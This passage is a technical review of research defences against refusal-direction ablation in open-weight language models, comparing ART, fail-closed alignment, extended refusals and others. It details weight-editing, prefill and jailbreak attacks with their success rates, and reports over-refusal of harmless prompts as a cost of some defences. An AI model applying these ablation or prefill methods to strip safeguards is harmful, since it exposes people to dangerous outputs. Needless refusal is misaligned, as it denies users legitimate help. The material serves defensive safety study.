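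At p = 0.3, ablating the original direction succeeds on only 11.1% of requests, while ablating a re-estimated one succeeds on 73.5%. The model seems to have moved its refusal signal to a new direction, which is the risk of training against a fixed vector. At p = 0.5, ablating the re-estimated direction also stops working. The method ablates a position only when both draws equal 1, so p = 0.3 ablates only 9% of positions and leaves about ten layers, on average, after the last ablation. This may partly explain the sudden change. It is less clear why stronger ablation would stop the model from moving the signal, and the Llama-2 result suggests that it doesn't always.

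Removing the harmful openings from training raised the success rate of prefilling on Llama-3 from 0.4% to 83.7% and of GCG from 2% to 50%, while ablation remained ineffective. Training a model to refuse without the direction therefore protects it against ablation but does not teach it to recover from a harmful opening.

Xie and colleagues also replaced the fixed direction with other choices. When they used a separate direction for each layer, the re-estimated ablation succeeded on 77.4% of requests. When they recomputed the direction during training, as ReFAT does, it succeeded on 75.8%, though this version is not a direct replication of ReFAT. These results are hard to reconcile with the 10.4% that Yu and colleagues reported for ReFAT on the same model. The difference may come from the attacks, since Yu and colleagues removed a separate direction at each layer in both training and testing,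 while Xie and colleagues tested with one direction across all layers. A model could learn to keep refusing under the first kind of removal and still depend on the direction used in the second. But prefilling also succeeded on 76.2% of requests against the version with recomputed directions, even though training on harmful openings should have prevented that, so this version's failure against ablation may have had another cause.

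### Safeguards against fine-tuning fail under ablation

ART came from a different line of work, on safeguards against fine-tuning a model on harmful examples. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, posted in May 2026, Kuo, Smith and Yadav tested whether two of these safeguards also resist attacks that involve no training.

The first, tampering attack resistance (TAR), simulates several steps of harmful fine-tuning at each training step, measures the resulting model's preference for harmful answers over refusals, and adjusts the original weights to reduce that preference. The second, SEAM, from *Self-Destructive Language Model* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025), makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general performance. Let g_h be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and g_b the gradient of the loss on harmless ones. A small harmful fine-tuning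 step of size η changes the weights by −ηg_h, and so changes the harmless loss by about −η(g_h · g_b). SEAM trains the model so that the two gradients point in opposite directions. This makes g_h · g_b negative, so each harmful fine-tuning step increases the harmless loss.

Both safeguards assume that the attacker will follow a gradient. Ablation changes the weights with a formula instead, and prefilling leaves them alone. Kuo and colleagues applied both attacks to Llama-3.1-8B and obtained these attack success rates:

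| Test set | Safeguard | No attack | Prefill | Ablation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | None | 13% | 20% | 85% | 86% |
| | SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 73% |
| | TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 28% |
| AdvBench | None | 5% | 10% | 97% | 99% |
| | SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% | 88% |
| | TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% | 43% |
| HarmBench | None | 7% | 11% | 97% | 98% |
| | SEAM | 1% | 10% | 93% | 87% |
| | TAR | 29% | 27% | 33% | 38% |

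SEAM gave almost no protection against ablation. TAR did better, but how much better is uncertain, because a separate analysis of the same full search gives 77% for TAR on HarmBench instead of 33%, and 68% on AdvBench instead of 62%. TAR also lowered the model's MMLU score from 68.0 to 47.4, while SEAM lowered it to 63.0. A weaker model may give fewer harmful answers partly because it gives fewer good answers of any kind.

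Kuo and colleagues also counted ablation successes generously. The attacker could choose among 96 edited versions of the model, which differed in layer and strength, and a request counted as a success if any version answered it. When the attacker had to commit to one version, chosen on separate prompts, ablation still succeeded against SEAM on 58% of BeaverTails requests and 84% of AdvBench requests, but against TAR on only 6% and 30%. Much of TAR's failure, but not SEAM's, therefore depends on the way successes were counted.

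Kuo and colleagues attribute the failures to the great deal of harmful knowledge a model learns from its original training text, before safety training. The model already has this knowledge, so an attacker often only needs to stop it from refusing, not teach it anything new. Safeguards that make new harmful training difficult don't remove this knowledge.

Prefilling and ablation can also reinforce each other. On a SEAM-protected model with 3 billion parameters, prefilling succeeded on 20% of BeaverTails requests and ablation on 41%, but together they succeeded on 80%. Xie and colleagues tested DeepRefusal against each attack separately but not against the combination.

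### Training against the most damaging layer

ART adds a simulated ablation to the training loop. At each step it takes a batch of harmful answers, y⁻, and refusals, y⁺, and does the following:

1. Measure the loss c₀ on the harmful answers. A low loss means the model finds them likely.
2. Estimate a direction r̂ at every layer by difference in means.
3. For each layer in turn, edit only that layer's output matrices and measure the loss on the harmful answers again.
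4. Keep the edit that lowers this loss most.
5. Update the original weights so that the edited model finds the harmful answers less likely and the unedited model still produces the refusals.

Suppose c₀ is 3.0 and a model has three layers. If editing them one at a time gives losses of 2.8, 1.9 and 2.5, the reductions are 0.2, 1.1 and 0.5, so ART trains against the edit to the second layer. The search needs only one forward pass per layer, and Kuo and colleagues run it only every 10 steps to save time. They use y⁻ and y⁺ for harmful and refusing replies in one place and for harmful and harmless prompts in another, so it is unclear exactly which activations they contrast to compute the direction.

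With θ for the original weights, θ̃ for the edited ones and CE for the cross-entropy loss, the two parts of the training loss are

L_ar = −log(CE(θ̃, y⁻) + ε)

L_ret = CE(θ, y⁺)

where ε is a small constant. Minimising L_ar makes the harmful answers less likely under the edited model. The logarithm weakens the push as it succeeds, since the gradient of L_ar is the gradient of CE divided by −(CE + ε). At a loss of 0.5 the multiplier is about 2, and at a loss of 5 it is about 0.2. This discourages training from wrecking the model in pursuit of an ever higher loss. The update is

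θ ← θ − η(γ_ar ∇_θ̃ L_ar + γ_ret ∇_θ L_ret)

with γ_ar = 1 and γ_ret = 2.

As a shortcut, ART computes the first gradient with respect to the edited weights but applies it to the original ones. An edited matrix is W′ = WP, where P = I − αr̂r̂ᵀ and α is the strength of the edit. With activations written as row vectors, this is the usual weight edit with an adjustable strength. If G is the gradient with respect to W′, the chain rule gives GP as the gradient with respect to W, with r̂ held fixed. ART applies G itself. For example, with α = 1, r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and a row of G equal to (2, 1), the exact gradient is (0.8, −0.6), while ART applies (2, 1). The difference, (1.2, 1.6), lies along r̂, so the same edit would erase the change it makes to the original matrix, and the edited model would be unaffected.

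The shortcut also treats r̂ as fixed, although it depends on the weights. A full gradient would include how each update changes the direction the attacker will find next. ART accounts for this change only when it estimates the direction again, but it avoids differentiating through the estimate and the choice of layer, which would take much more computation.

### How far ART lowers the success rate

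Kuo and colleagues ran their main test of ART on Gemma-3-1B and a second test on Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows how often ablation succeeded on BeaverTails requests.

| Model | Existing safeguard | Without ART | With ART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | None | 93% | 49% |
| | SEAM | 80% | 64% |
| | TAR | 76% | 55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 99% | 65% |
| | SEAM | 98% | 78% |
| | TAR | 83% | 67% |

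ART helped in every case, most of all when the model had no other safeguard. On Gemma, ART alone protected better against ablation than ART combined with SEAM or TAR. Adding a prefilled opening to the ablation raised the attack success rate against ART alone from 49% to 67%.

The Llama test used a different judge and set of requests, and these choices clearly affect the measured success rate. Ablation succeeded against the TAR version of Llama-3.1-8B 83% of the time here, compared with 26% in the earlier BeaverTails test. The figures with and without ART can be compared within each model, but not between Gemma and Llama.

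ART alone did not protect Llama against harmful fine-tuning, which succeeded 76.8% of the time with ART and 76.6% without it. Combining ART with TAR lowered that rate to 43.0%, compared with 50.4% for TAR alone. With ART, Gemma's refusal rate on everyday instructions from Alpaca rose from 0% to 11%. This over-refusal is more serious than occasional mistakes on borderline questions, because these prompts do not resemble harmful requests. On the TAR version, however, ART lowered the refusal rate from 13.5% to 5%.

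### Why many attacks still succeed against ART

ReFAT, DeepRefusal and ART all simulate ablation, but they differ in which ablation they use and what they train the model to do under it.

| | ReFAT | DeepRefusal | ART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | One per layer, recomputed every 4 steps | One for the whole model, fixed before training | One per layer, but only the most damaging is removed |
| What is random | Whether to ablate a harmful prompt | Which layers and tokens to ablate | Only the choice of training examples |
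| What the method searches for | Nothing | The best direction, once | The most damaging layer, every 10 steps |
| Goal under ablation | Produce a refusal | Produce a refusal, even after a harmful opening | Make known harmful answers unlikely |

ART's search makes its simulated attack stronger than one on a randomly chosen layer, but it trains against only the worst layer at any one time. The attacker in Kuo and colleagues' test could try every layer at several strengths and needed only one attempt to work, so even a small weakness could lead to a high success rate. On the SEAM version of Llama-3.1-8B, for example, a single randomly chosen edit succeeded on 4% of AdvBench requests, but for 96% of requests, at least one of the 96 edits succeeded. ART would have to protect against nearly every edit to score well on this measure.

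Results from Brugere and colleagues fit this explanation. In their tests on Qwen2.5-7B, ART lowered the average harm score under standard ablation from 0.801 to 0.160, but an automated search over possible edits raised it to 0.598.

The training was also short. Kuo and colleagues, who call ART an initial approach, trained Gemma for 200 steps with 4 examples per step to keep the method light. They trained Llama for 1,000 steps, and ablation still succeeded on 65% of requests, so it isn't clear that longer training would be enough.

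ART's training goal may be another limit. ReFAT and DeepRefusal train the ablated model to refuse, while ART only makes particular harmful answers less likely. A request usually has many other harmful answers that training never penalised, and the model keeps the knowledge needed to produce them. Kuo and colleagues therefore expect lasting protection to require removing that knowledge.

Researchers also disagree about whether a defended model should keep harmful and harmless prompts apart internally. Kuo and colleagues found that TAR, the safeguard most resistant to ablation in their main tests, also separated the two kinds of prompt most clearly after the attack. They suggest that a model needs this distinction to refuse, though their evidence is a set of two-dimensional plots for a few models. Brugere and colleagues consider this separation the weakness that ReFAT, DeepRefusal and ART share.

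## Training several refusal directions that work independently

ReFAT, DeepRefusal and ART train a model to withstand the removal of one direction at a time. Fail-closed alignment, which Coalson and Hong posted in February 2026, removes a growing set of directions during training. The goal is to give the model several separate ways to refuse, so that the others still work if an attacker removes one. The idea builds on a dispute about how many refusal directions ordinary models have.

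### How many directions refusal has

Arditi and colleagues showed that removing one direction stops most refusals, but this doesn't rule out others. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for others with gradient descent instead of averaging activations. Their refusal direction optimisation (RDO) starts from a random vector r and adjusts it to reduce

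L = λ₁L_ablate + λ₂L_add + λ₃L_retain

L_ablate is low when the model answers harmful requests with r removed. L_add is low when the model refuses harmless requests with r added. L_retain is low when removing r leaves the replies to harmless requests unchanged. The λs set the weight of each goal.

They then extended the search from single vectors to regions they call concept cones. A cone consists of every combination λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N in which the vectors b are at right angles to one another and no λ is negative. Every direction in the cone should pass the same tests as r. They found cones of up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, but as the number of dimensions grew, more of the directions they sampled from each cone failed to stop refusals.

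*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared directions for 11 categories of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The categories included harmful requests, such as hate speech, and requests that lacked necessary information or assumed that the model had a body. On Gemma-2-9B, the directions were related but distinct, with cosine similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6. Yet adding almost any of them made the models refuse nearly everything, harmful or not. The choice of direction mostly changed the wording of the refusal, for example from a moral objection to a statement that the model is not human. Refusal rates were close to 100% at the strengths used in the main results, so differences in how strongly the directions cause refusal would be hard to detect there.

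Removing the directions gave a less uniform result. Most single-category directions reversed less than a quarter of refusals on a mixed set of prompts, but one direction estimated from all 11 categories together reversed 70% to 87%. Geometry may explain part of the difference. If 11 equal-length vectors had pairwise cosine similarities of 0.5, their average would have a similarity of about 0.74 with each, so removing the average would take away more of each vector than removing any one of the others. Joad and colleagues also write that removing their safety direction makes safety refusals collapse, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that it reversed only 1.8% of refusals on Gemma.

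GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, seems to lack a single direction whose removal stops it refusing and leaves its output coherent. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tried three directions. Removing one estimated at the end of the prompt reversed 4% of refusals, and removing one from the last token of the reasoning reversed none. Removing a third, averaged over the reasoning, ended 88% of refusals, but only by making the output incoherent. A gradient search might still find a direction that works. Even with no direction removed, the model complied with 6 of 10 requests that it had otherwise refused when its reasoning began with an argument in favour of the request.

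The same study found that removing one direction eliminated refusals on OLMo-3-7B and Qwen2.5-7B but only reduced them from 90% to 47.5% on Llama-3.1-8B. Reblitz-Richardson edited only one layer, which is weaker than the usual method of editing every layer. When Coalson and Hong removed the direction throughout the closely related Llama-3-8B, the attack succeeded on 92% of requests.

### Several directions can still share one point of failure

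These findings are compatible. Many directions can influence refusal even though removing one of them is usually enough to stop it. A toy model shows why. Suppose a model detects harm with two signals, a and b, which both equal 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. Compare two rules for when it refuses:

| Signals after the attack | Refuse if a + b > 1.5 | Refuse if a > 0.8 or b > 0.8 |
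|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1 | Refuses | Refuses |
| a = 0, b = 1 | Complies | Refuses |
| a = 1, b = 0 | Complies | Refuses |
| a = 0, b = 0 | Complies | Complies |

A model with two refusal directions has representational redundancy, because both directions carry information about harm. If the model needs both signals to refuse, an attacker can stop it from refusing by removing either one. The model has functional redundancy only if either signal is enough to make it refuse, so that the attacker has to remove both.

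Concept cones are evidence that a model represents refusal redundantly. Wollschläger and colleagues count a direction only if removing it alone makes the model answer harmful requests, so a direction with a working backup would fail their test. A larger cone gives an attacker more directions to choose from without making the model any harder to attack.

They also found that directions at right angles can depend on each other. Removing v from a vector x doesn't change its component along r if r and v are at right angles, since rᵀ(x − vvᵀx) = rᵀx. But later layers compute their outputs from the altered vector and may then write less along r. This happened in Gemma-2-2B, where removing either of two perpendicular refusal directions weakened the other in later layers. They therefore propose a stricter condition, representational independence, which requires that at every layer l

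cos(x_l, r) = cos(x_l with v removed, r)

and the same with r and v swapped. In other words, removing one direction must not change how strongly the other appears anywhere in the network.

They found several directions that approximately met this condition and still affected refusal, though each new one tended to have a weaker effect. On Gemma-2-2B, the attack success rate rose steadily as they removed more of these directions, and with four removed it was higher than with the difference in means removed. This resembles the first toy rule, where each signal contributes to a total. Even perfect representational independence would not by itself provide a backup, because the condition covers only whether the signals affect each other, not how the model combines them. In the toy example, a and b are independent under both rules.

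### How fail-closed alignment trains new directions

Coalson and Hong borrow their terms from engineering. A firewall that lets all traffic through when it breaks fails open, while one that blocks everything fails closed. They argue that ordinary refusal training produces models that fail open, because the loss of one direction leads to compliance. To change this, they repeat the following steps K times, with K = 10 in their experiments:

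1. Search the current model for a refusal direction r_k with RDO, starting from the difference in means.
2. Add r_k to the set of all directions found so far.
3. Fine-tune the model to refuse harmful requests while the whole set is missing from its activations.
4. In the same training pass, keep its replies to harmless requests close to those of the original model.

Removing several directions takes some care because they may not be at right angles. The method first computes a matrix Q whose columns are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the same space as r₁, …, r_k. It then replaces every activation h with

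h′ = h − QQᵀh

For example, let r₁ = (1, 0, 0), r₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (2, 1, 3). The two directions span the plane of the first two coordinates, so h′ = (0, 0, 3). Removing r₁ and then r₂ separately would give (−0.48, 0.36, 3), which again has a component along r₁. Projecting out the whole span prevents the model from using any combination of the directions. The method applies this projection at every layer and token position whenever it trains on a harmful request.

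The loss for a harmful request x with refusal y is

L_safe = −Σ log P(y_t | x, y_{<t}, with the span removed)

where the sum runs over the tokens of the refusal. For a harmless request, nothing is removed, and the loss is

L_util = Σ KL(P_original ‖ P_current)

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they match. Here it compares the two models' predictions for each next token. Training minimises L_safe + λL_util, with λ = 1. Without the second term (λ = 0), Gemma-2-2B answered only 40.8% of harmless prompts. With λ = 2, the largest value tested, it answered 94.5%, while the average attack success rate rose only from 0.1% to 1.8%.

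The training data contain 5,000 harmful requests, 4,500 Alpaca instructions and 200 XSTest prompts. The original model writes the replies, and a keyword filter discards harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. The exception is Llama-2-7B, which already refused many harmless prompts, so Coalson and Hong took its XSTest answers from Llama-3-8B. Many earlier defences train on refusals written by another model, which can reward the defended model for imitating the other model's tone and phrasing instead of finding a new way to recognise harm. When Coalson and Hong trained Gemma-2-2B on such replies, the attack success rate was almost twice as high as with its own replies, and the model refused more harmless prompts.

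Each update needs about two forward and two backward passes, far fewer than LAT or CAT. Updating only a LoRA adapter worked about as well as updating all the weights on the two models where both were tested.

### Results against jailbreak prompts

The main tests used five models, 200 harmful requests and six attacks that change only the prompt: GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, jailbreak templates collected online, persuasive rewording, and FlipAttack, which reverses the order of the words and asks the model to restore it. Coalson and Hong optimised GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR separately against each defended model. The table gives the average attack success rate over the six attacks.

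| Model | No defence | LAT | DeepRefusal | Fail-closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 14.2% | 1.3% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.9% | 2.0% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 40.9% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47.5% | 3.2% | 7.4% | 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 28.5% | 0.6% | 2.7% | 1.1% |

Fail-closed training reduced the average attack success rate by between 90.3% and 97.3%, depending on the model, to an overall average of 1.6%. DeepRefusal averaged 3.3% and LAT 2.1%, but the difference between fail-closed training and LAT was not statistically significant. The most successful attack after fail-closed training was FlipAttack on Gemma-2-9B, which succeeded on 21.5% of requests.

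Fail-closed training had a clearer advantage on harmless requests. The fail-closed models answered 88.5% of them on average, compared with 70.5% to 77.8% for the other defences. These figures give equal weight to a set of 1,000 ordinary Alpaca prompts and a set of 50 XSTest prompts. On XSTest alone, average compliance fell from 92.4% without a defence to 79.6% with fail-closed training, and on Llama-2-7B it fell from 72% to 46%. General knowledge scores barely changed.

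A later test on IBM's Granite-4.1-8B showed the same trade-off. Jailbreaks succeeded 0.7% of the time against DeepRefusal and 1.9% of the time against the fail-closed model, but DeepRefusal answered only 38% of the XSTest prompts, while the fail-closed model answered all of them.

On Gemma-2-2B, seven rounds of training cut the average success rate of the four strongest attacks from 54.8% to 1.2%, with most of the drop in the first four or five rounds. When each round removed only its newest direction instead of the full set, the final success rate was about five times as high.

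### Results when directions are removed

Resistance to jailbreak prompts doesn't guarantee resistance to weight edits. A prompt can change the activations only in ways that some sequence of tokens can produce, while an attacker with the weights can set a component of the activations to exactly zero at every layer. In the fail-closed version of Llama-3-8B, jailbreak prompts weakened the first five learned directions by 10% to 58% but did not eliminate them.

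Coalson and Hong tested this stronger attack separately on four models. They removed either the difference in means or a direction found with RDO, one at a time, from the activations. This has the same effect as editing the corresponding weights. The success rates were:

| Model | Direction removed | No defence | CAT | DeepRefusal | Fail-closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Difference in means | 66.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
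| | RDO | 63.5% | 3.5% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | Difference in means | 92.0% | 0.0% | 16.0% | 0.0% |
| | RDO | 93.0% | 13.5% | 37.5% | 17.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Difference in means | 91.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | RDO | 93.0% | 1.0% | 22.0% | 1.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Difference in means | 60.0% | 0.0% | 9.0% | 0.0% |
| | RDO | 44.0% | 25.0% | 6.5% | 0.0% |

Fail-closed training had the lowest average, at 2.5%. In the defended Llama-3-8B, removing the difference in means no longer worked at all, but the gradient search still found a direction whose removal worked on 17% of requests. DeepRefusal did much worse on this model than in its developers' tests, where removing a re-estimated difference in means almost never worked.

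CAT came second, with an average of 5.5%, although it never identifies a refusal direction. On Llama-3-8B, it did slightly better than fail-closed training. Good scores on this test therefore don't prove that a model has several refusal directions. But the Llama-3-8B model trained with CAT answered only 18% of harmless XSTest prompts, so part of its resistance may come from refusing too readily.

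Another test zeroed individual neurons that mattered for harmful prompts but not for harmless ones. On three of the four undefended models, this attack succeeded at least 85% of the time while the models lost less than 8% of their accuracy on ordinary tasks. The fail-closed models lost about 19% before the attack reached that success rate on any of them. This extends the result to a second kind of weight edit. But the test scored each reply by whether it opened with a refusal phrase, so it may have counted some broken replies as successful attacks.

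### Whether the learned directions are independent

Coalson and Hong describe the learned directions as causally independent, meaning that each can produce a refusal without the others. In one test on Llama-3-8B, they added each of the ten directions, one at a time, to the activations for harmless prompts. Five directions reduced compliance to below 80%, and three of those reduced it to below 10%. On the two Gemma models, only two directions reduced it to below 10%. Some of the learned directions can therefore trigger refusal alone, but most do so weakly.

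Adding a direction is also an imperfect test of whether it can serve as a backup, because a large enough artificial signal can cause refusal even if the natural signal can't do so alone. Under the first toy rule, removing either signal stops the refusal, yet raising a from 0 to 2 on a harmless request makes the model refuse because the total exceeds 1.5.

The second test removed the directions cumulatively: first r₁, then r₁ and r₂, and so on. The attack success rate rose from 0% to 1% with all ten removed, compared with 97% for the version trained against only the newest direction. This is strong evidence that removing the whole set during training changes how the model refuses.

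This result is weaker evidence that the ten directions back each other up. If the model still refuses with all ten removed, something outside their span must be enough to produce a refusal. That other mechanism could account for every result in the cumulative test, even if none of the ten directions could replace another. The final round of training also rewards refusal with all ten removed, so the 1% figure mainly shows that the training carried over to new prompts. Testing whether the directions back each other up would require disabling the outside mechanism first, then leaving one learned direction in place at a time.

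The method also requires little separation between the directions. It accepts a new unit-length direction if its component outside the span of the earlier ones is longer than 0.00001, so two directions can be less than a thousandth of a degree apart. This condition guarantees linear independence but not representational independence, and any larger separation has to come from training.

The model's activations suggest that it refuses mainly through fewer than ten directions. Directions r₁ to r₅ had cosine similarities of about 0.07 to 0.08 with the activations on harmful prompts and at most 0.03 on harmless ones. For directions r₆ to r₁₀, the similarities were close to zero on both. Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds may have taught the model to refuse through nonlinear operations that a search for directions can't capture.

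The search method may also explain this. Each round looks for a single direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing, with the earlier directions still in place. If the first few rounds create working backups, removing any single direction no longer stops refusal, and later searches may return directions the model hardly uses. Searching with the earlier directions removed would expose whatever the model then uses to refuse.

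### What happens if an attacker searches again

An attacker with the weights can remove each direction they find and search for another. The defender has to retrain the model after finding each direction, but the attacker doesn't, and the defence doesn't limit how many times the attacker can search. Each round of training teaches the model to refuse without the directions found so far. No later round removes the mechanism that the last round creates, so an attacker who has found all the earlier directions can still search for another.

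That search might still fail if the remaining mechanism is nonlinear, because removing a direction may not disable it. Each removal could also damage the model, although 11 directions make up less than 0.3% of the 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3-8B. In undefended models, removing several directions can work very well. For Qwen2.5-7B, *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports a success rate of 65% after removing one difference-in-means direction and 96% after removing five directions found by another method.

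The published tests of fail-closed alignment remove either one direction found on the finished model or the ten directions from training. None repeats the search after removing the directions already found, so they don't show whether the model would keep refusing under that attack. The 17% attack success rate on Llama-3-8B comes from removing a single direction, and removing several might succeed more often. The gains from extra training rounds don't show how well the model resists repeated searches either, because Coalson and Hong measured them with jailbreak prompts and also used jailbreak prompts to choose which round's model to keep. Brugere and colleagues did not include fail-closed alignment among the seven defences they compared.

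An attacker may be able to get past some models' refusals without finding another direction. Coalson and Hong also tried prefill attacks, which their training does not simulate. The defence reduced the attacks' average success rate over the five models from 49.6% to 21.7%, and to 5.5% or less on both Gemma models and Qwen2.5-14B. But prefilling still worked on 83.5% to 87.5% of requests to the fail-closed Llama-3-8B, even though jailbreak prompts succeeded least often on that model.

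## Changing how refusals are written in the training data

ReFAT, DeepRefusal, ART and fail-closed alignment all ablate directions while the model learns to refuse. Extended-refusal fine-tuning uses ordinary training and changes only the text of the refusals. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) argue that models are easy to ablate because their refusals are short and nearly identical. Llama-2-7B, for example, opens with "I cannot provide" whether it is asked about intercepting Wi-Fi traffic, organised shoplifting or breaking into a cryptocurrency wallet. They suspect that training on such uniform text leaves a concentrated signal in the activations that an attacker can easily find and remove. If they are right, longer and richer refusals should spread the signal over more directions.

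### What an extended refusal contains

An extended refusal consists of a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal, and a short ethical reason. When asked how to spoof email addresses for phishing, the model explains what email spoofing is, then declines to give techniques, and finally says that phishing leads to identity theft and financial loss.

Abu Shairah and colleagues collected 4,289 harmful prompts from four public datasets and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write an extended refusal for each. They added 5,711 harmless instructions with ordinary answers to preserve helpfulness, then fine-tuned three chat models on all 10,000 examples.

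They estimated the attack directions on each model after its fine-tuning, so the defence did not benefit from an outdated estimate. Like Arditi and colleagues, they kept the candidate direction whose removal reduced refusals most, here requiring that more than 70% of replies stay coherent. They tested the models on CatQA, a set of 550 harmful questions. A larger Qwen model judged whether each reply was safe, and the refusal columns give the share of safe replies.

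| Model | Refusals in training | Refusal, no attack | Refusal, ablated | Coherence, ablated | MMLU, no attack | MMLU, ablated | Perplexity, no attack | Perplexity, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Original | 100.0% | 20.7% | 100.0% | 47.5 | 46.8 | 14.1 | 18.5 |
| | Extended | 100.0% | 92.7% | 89.1% | 46.4 | 41.8 | 16.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Original | 93.1% | 15.1% | 100.0% | 65.6 | 64.0 | 21.6 | 22.4 |
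| | Extended | 100.0% | 90.9% | 98.7% | 65.0 | 64.5 | 23.7 | 25.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Original | 93.8% | 13.6% | 100.0% | 60.9 | 59.6 | 24.1 | 24.7 |
| | Extended | 100.0% | 96.7% | 96.2% | 59.6 | 54.4 | 26.7 | 49.5 |

Ablation cut the original models' refusal rates by 78 to 80 percentage points, but it cut the extended-refusal models' rates by at most 9.1 points. A second judge, Llama Guard 3, gave similar refusal rates for the three attacked extended-refusal models: 90.4%, 94.6% and 89.3%, in the order of the table.

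### What the defence costs

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. For N tokens it equals

exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(token))

so a model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/50 has a perplexity of 50. Without an attack, extended-refusal training raised perplexity by 2.1 to 2.6 and lowered MMLU by 0.6 to 1.3 points. Ordinary users also have to read longer refusals. Abu Shairah and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, so the defended models may also turn away more harmless requests.

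The larger losses appear only after the attack. Ablation nearly doubled the perplexity of the defended 1.5-billion-parameter model, from 26.7 to 49.5, and made about one in nine of the defended Llama's replies incoherent. Abu Shairah and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal has become more entangled with the model's other abilities. Their search for a direction to ablate may also contribute. It finds one that stops refusals cleanly in an original model, but no candidate does so in a defended model, and the search may then select one that gains a few extra harmful answers by damaging the model.

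The damage also makes the refusal rates harder to interpret, because a safety judge can count gibberish as safe. On the attacked Llama, 10.9% of replies were incoherent. If the judge had marked all of them as safe, 81.8% of replies would be both coherent and safe, instead of 92.7%. That is still about four times the rate for the original model after ablation.

### What the distance between prompts can show

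To explain the result, Abu Shairah and colleagues averaged the models' final hidden states separately over harmful and harmless prompts, then measured the distance between the two averages, or centroids.

| Model | Refusals in training | Distance before ablation | Distance after ablation | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Original | 112.01 | 83.28 | 26% |
| | Extended | 74.64 | 60.99 | 18% |
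| Qwen2.5-3B | Original | 100.88 | 66.99 | 34% |
| | Extended | 79.59 | 71.94 | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Original | 76.25 | 47.46 | 38% |
| | Extended | 75.02 | 64.98 | 13% |

The distance shrank less in the extended-refusal models. Abu Shairah and colleagues conclude that these models can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones after ablation because they represent refusal in a more distributed way.

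The Llama figures don't fit this explanation well. After ablation, the original model has a distance of 83.28 and refuses 20.7% of harmful requests, while the extended-refusal model has a distance of 60.99 and refuses 92.7%. The ablated original's centroids are still further apart than the extended-refusal model's were before the attack, so a large distance is not enough for refusal. The relative reduction might matter more, since each model has its own scale, but the reductions for Llama, 26% and 18%, are too close to explain such different refusal rates on their own.

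Another reason this measurement can't show that refusal is distributed is that the gap between two centroids is a single vector, however many directions the model uses. If the gap is (3, 4), which has length 5, removing the direction (0.6, 0.8) reduces its length to 0, while removing (1, 0) leaves (0, 4), a reduction of only 20%. A small reduction at a given layer shows that the attacker's direction was poorly aligned with the gap there. Refusal might depend on many directions, or on one that the attacker failed to find.

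### Two other explanations

The attacker may have estimated the refusal direction from the wrong positions. An ordinary refusal starts with "I cannot", so the activations must already favour refusing by the end of the prompt. An extended refusal starts with an overview of the topic, as a helpful answer might, so the model can compute the refusal several sentences into its reply, when the overview ends. Abu Shairah and colleagues estimated their directions from positions in the prompt. The edit removes the chosen direction everywhere, including in the reply, but it leaves refusal intact if refusal depends on a different direction at that later point. An attacker could instead estimate the direction from activations at the end of the overview.

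The distances between centroids give this explanation some support. Extended-refusal training brought the centroids closer together before any attack in both Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-3B, as one would expect if harmful and harmless prompts now lead to similar openings. But the distance barely changed in the smaller Qwen model, so this explanation must be incomplete.

The extra training on refusals may also have helped, regardless of how the refusals were written. Abu Shairah and colleagues compared each defended model with the original, not with a copy fine-tuned on short refusals to the same 4,289 prompts. In earlier tests by Yu and colleagues, ordinary refusal training alone more than halved the success of ablation on Gemma-7B, though it hardly helped Llama-3-8B. The gains from extended refusals are larger, but part of them could have the same cause.

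The evidence is also narrow. Brugere and colleagues note in their survey that the original evaluation used one kind of ablation attack, no rival defences, three models with at most 7 billion parameters, and no repeated training runs. They did not include extended refusals in their own benchmark, and no independent replication seems to have appeared. Abu Shairah and colleagues also did not test jailbreak prompts or prefill attacks. Extended refusals might help against prefilling, because the model learns to decline after writing something else, as it does in DeepRefusal. But extended refusals open with neutral text, while a prefill attack starts the response with an agreement to help.

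### How the first word of a refusal shapes the direction

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, August 2026) makes the original hypothesis more precise. Labunets finds that refusals across many harmful topics come to depend on so few directions partly because of the first word of the refusal. He studied OLMo-2-1B, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI with 16 layers and 2,048-dimensional activations.

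Let h be the last layer's activation just before the reply begins. The model gives each possible next token k a score based on the product of h with an output vector w_k, and turns the scores into probabilities p_k. If the training refusal begins with token r, the loss on that token is −log p_r. Its gradient with respect to h is

g = Σ p_k w_k − w_r

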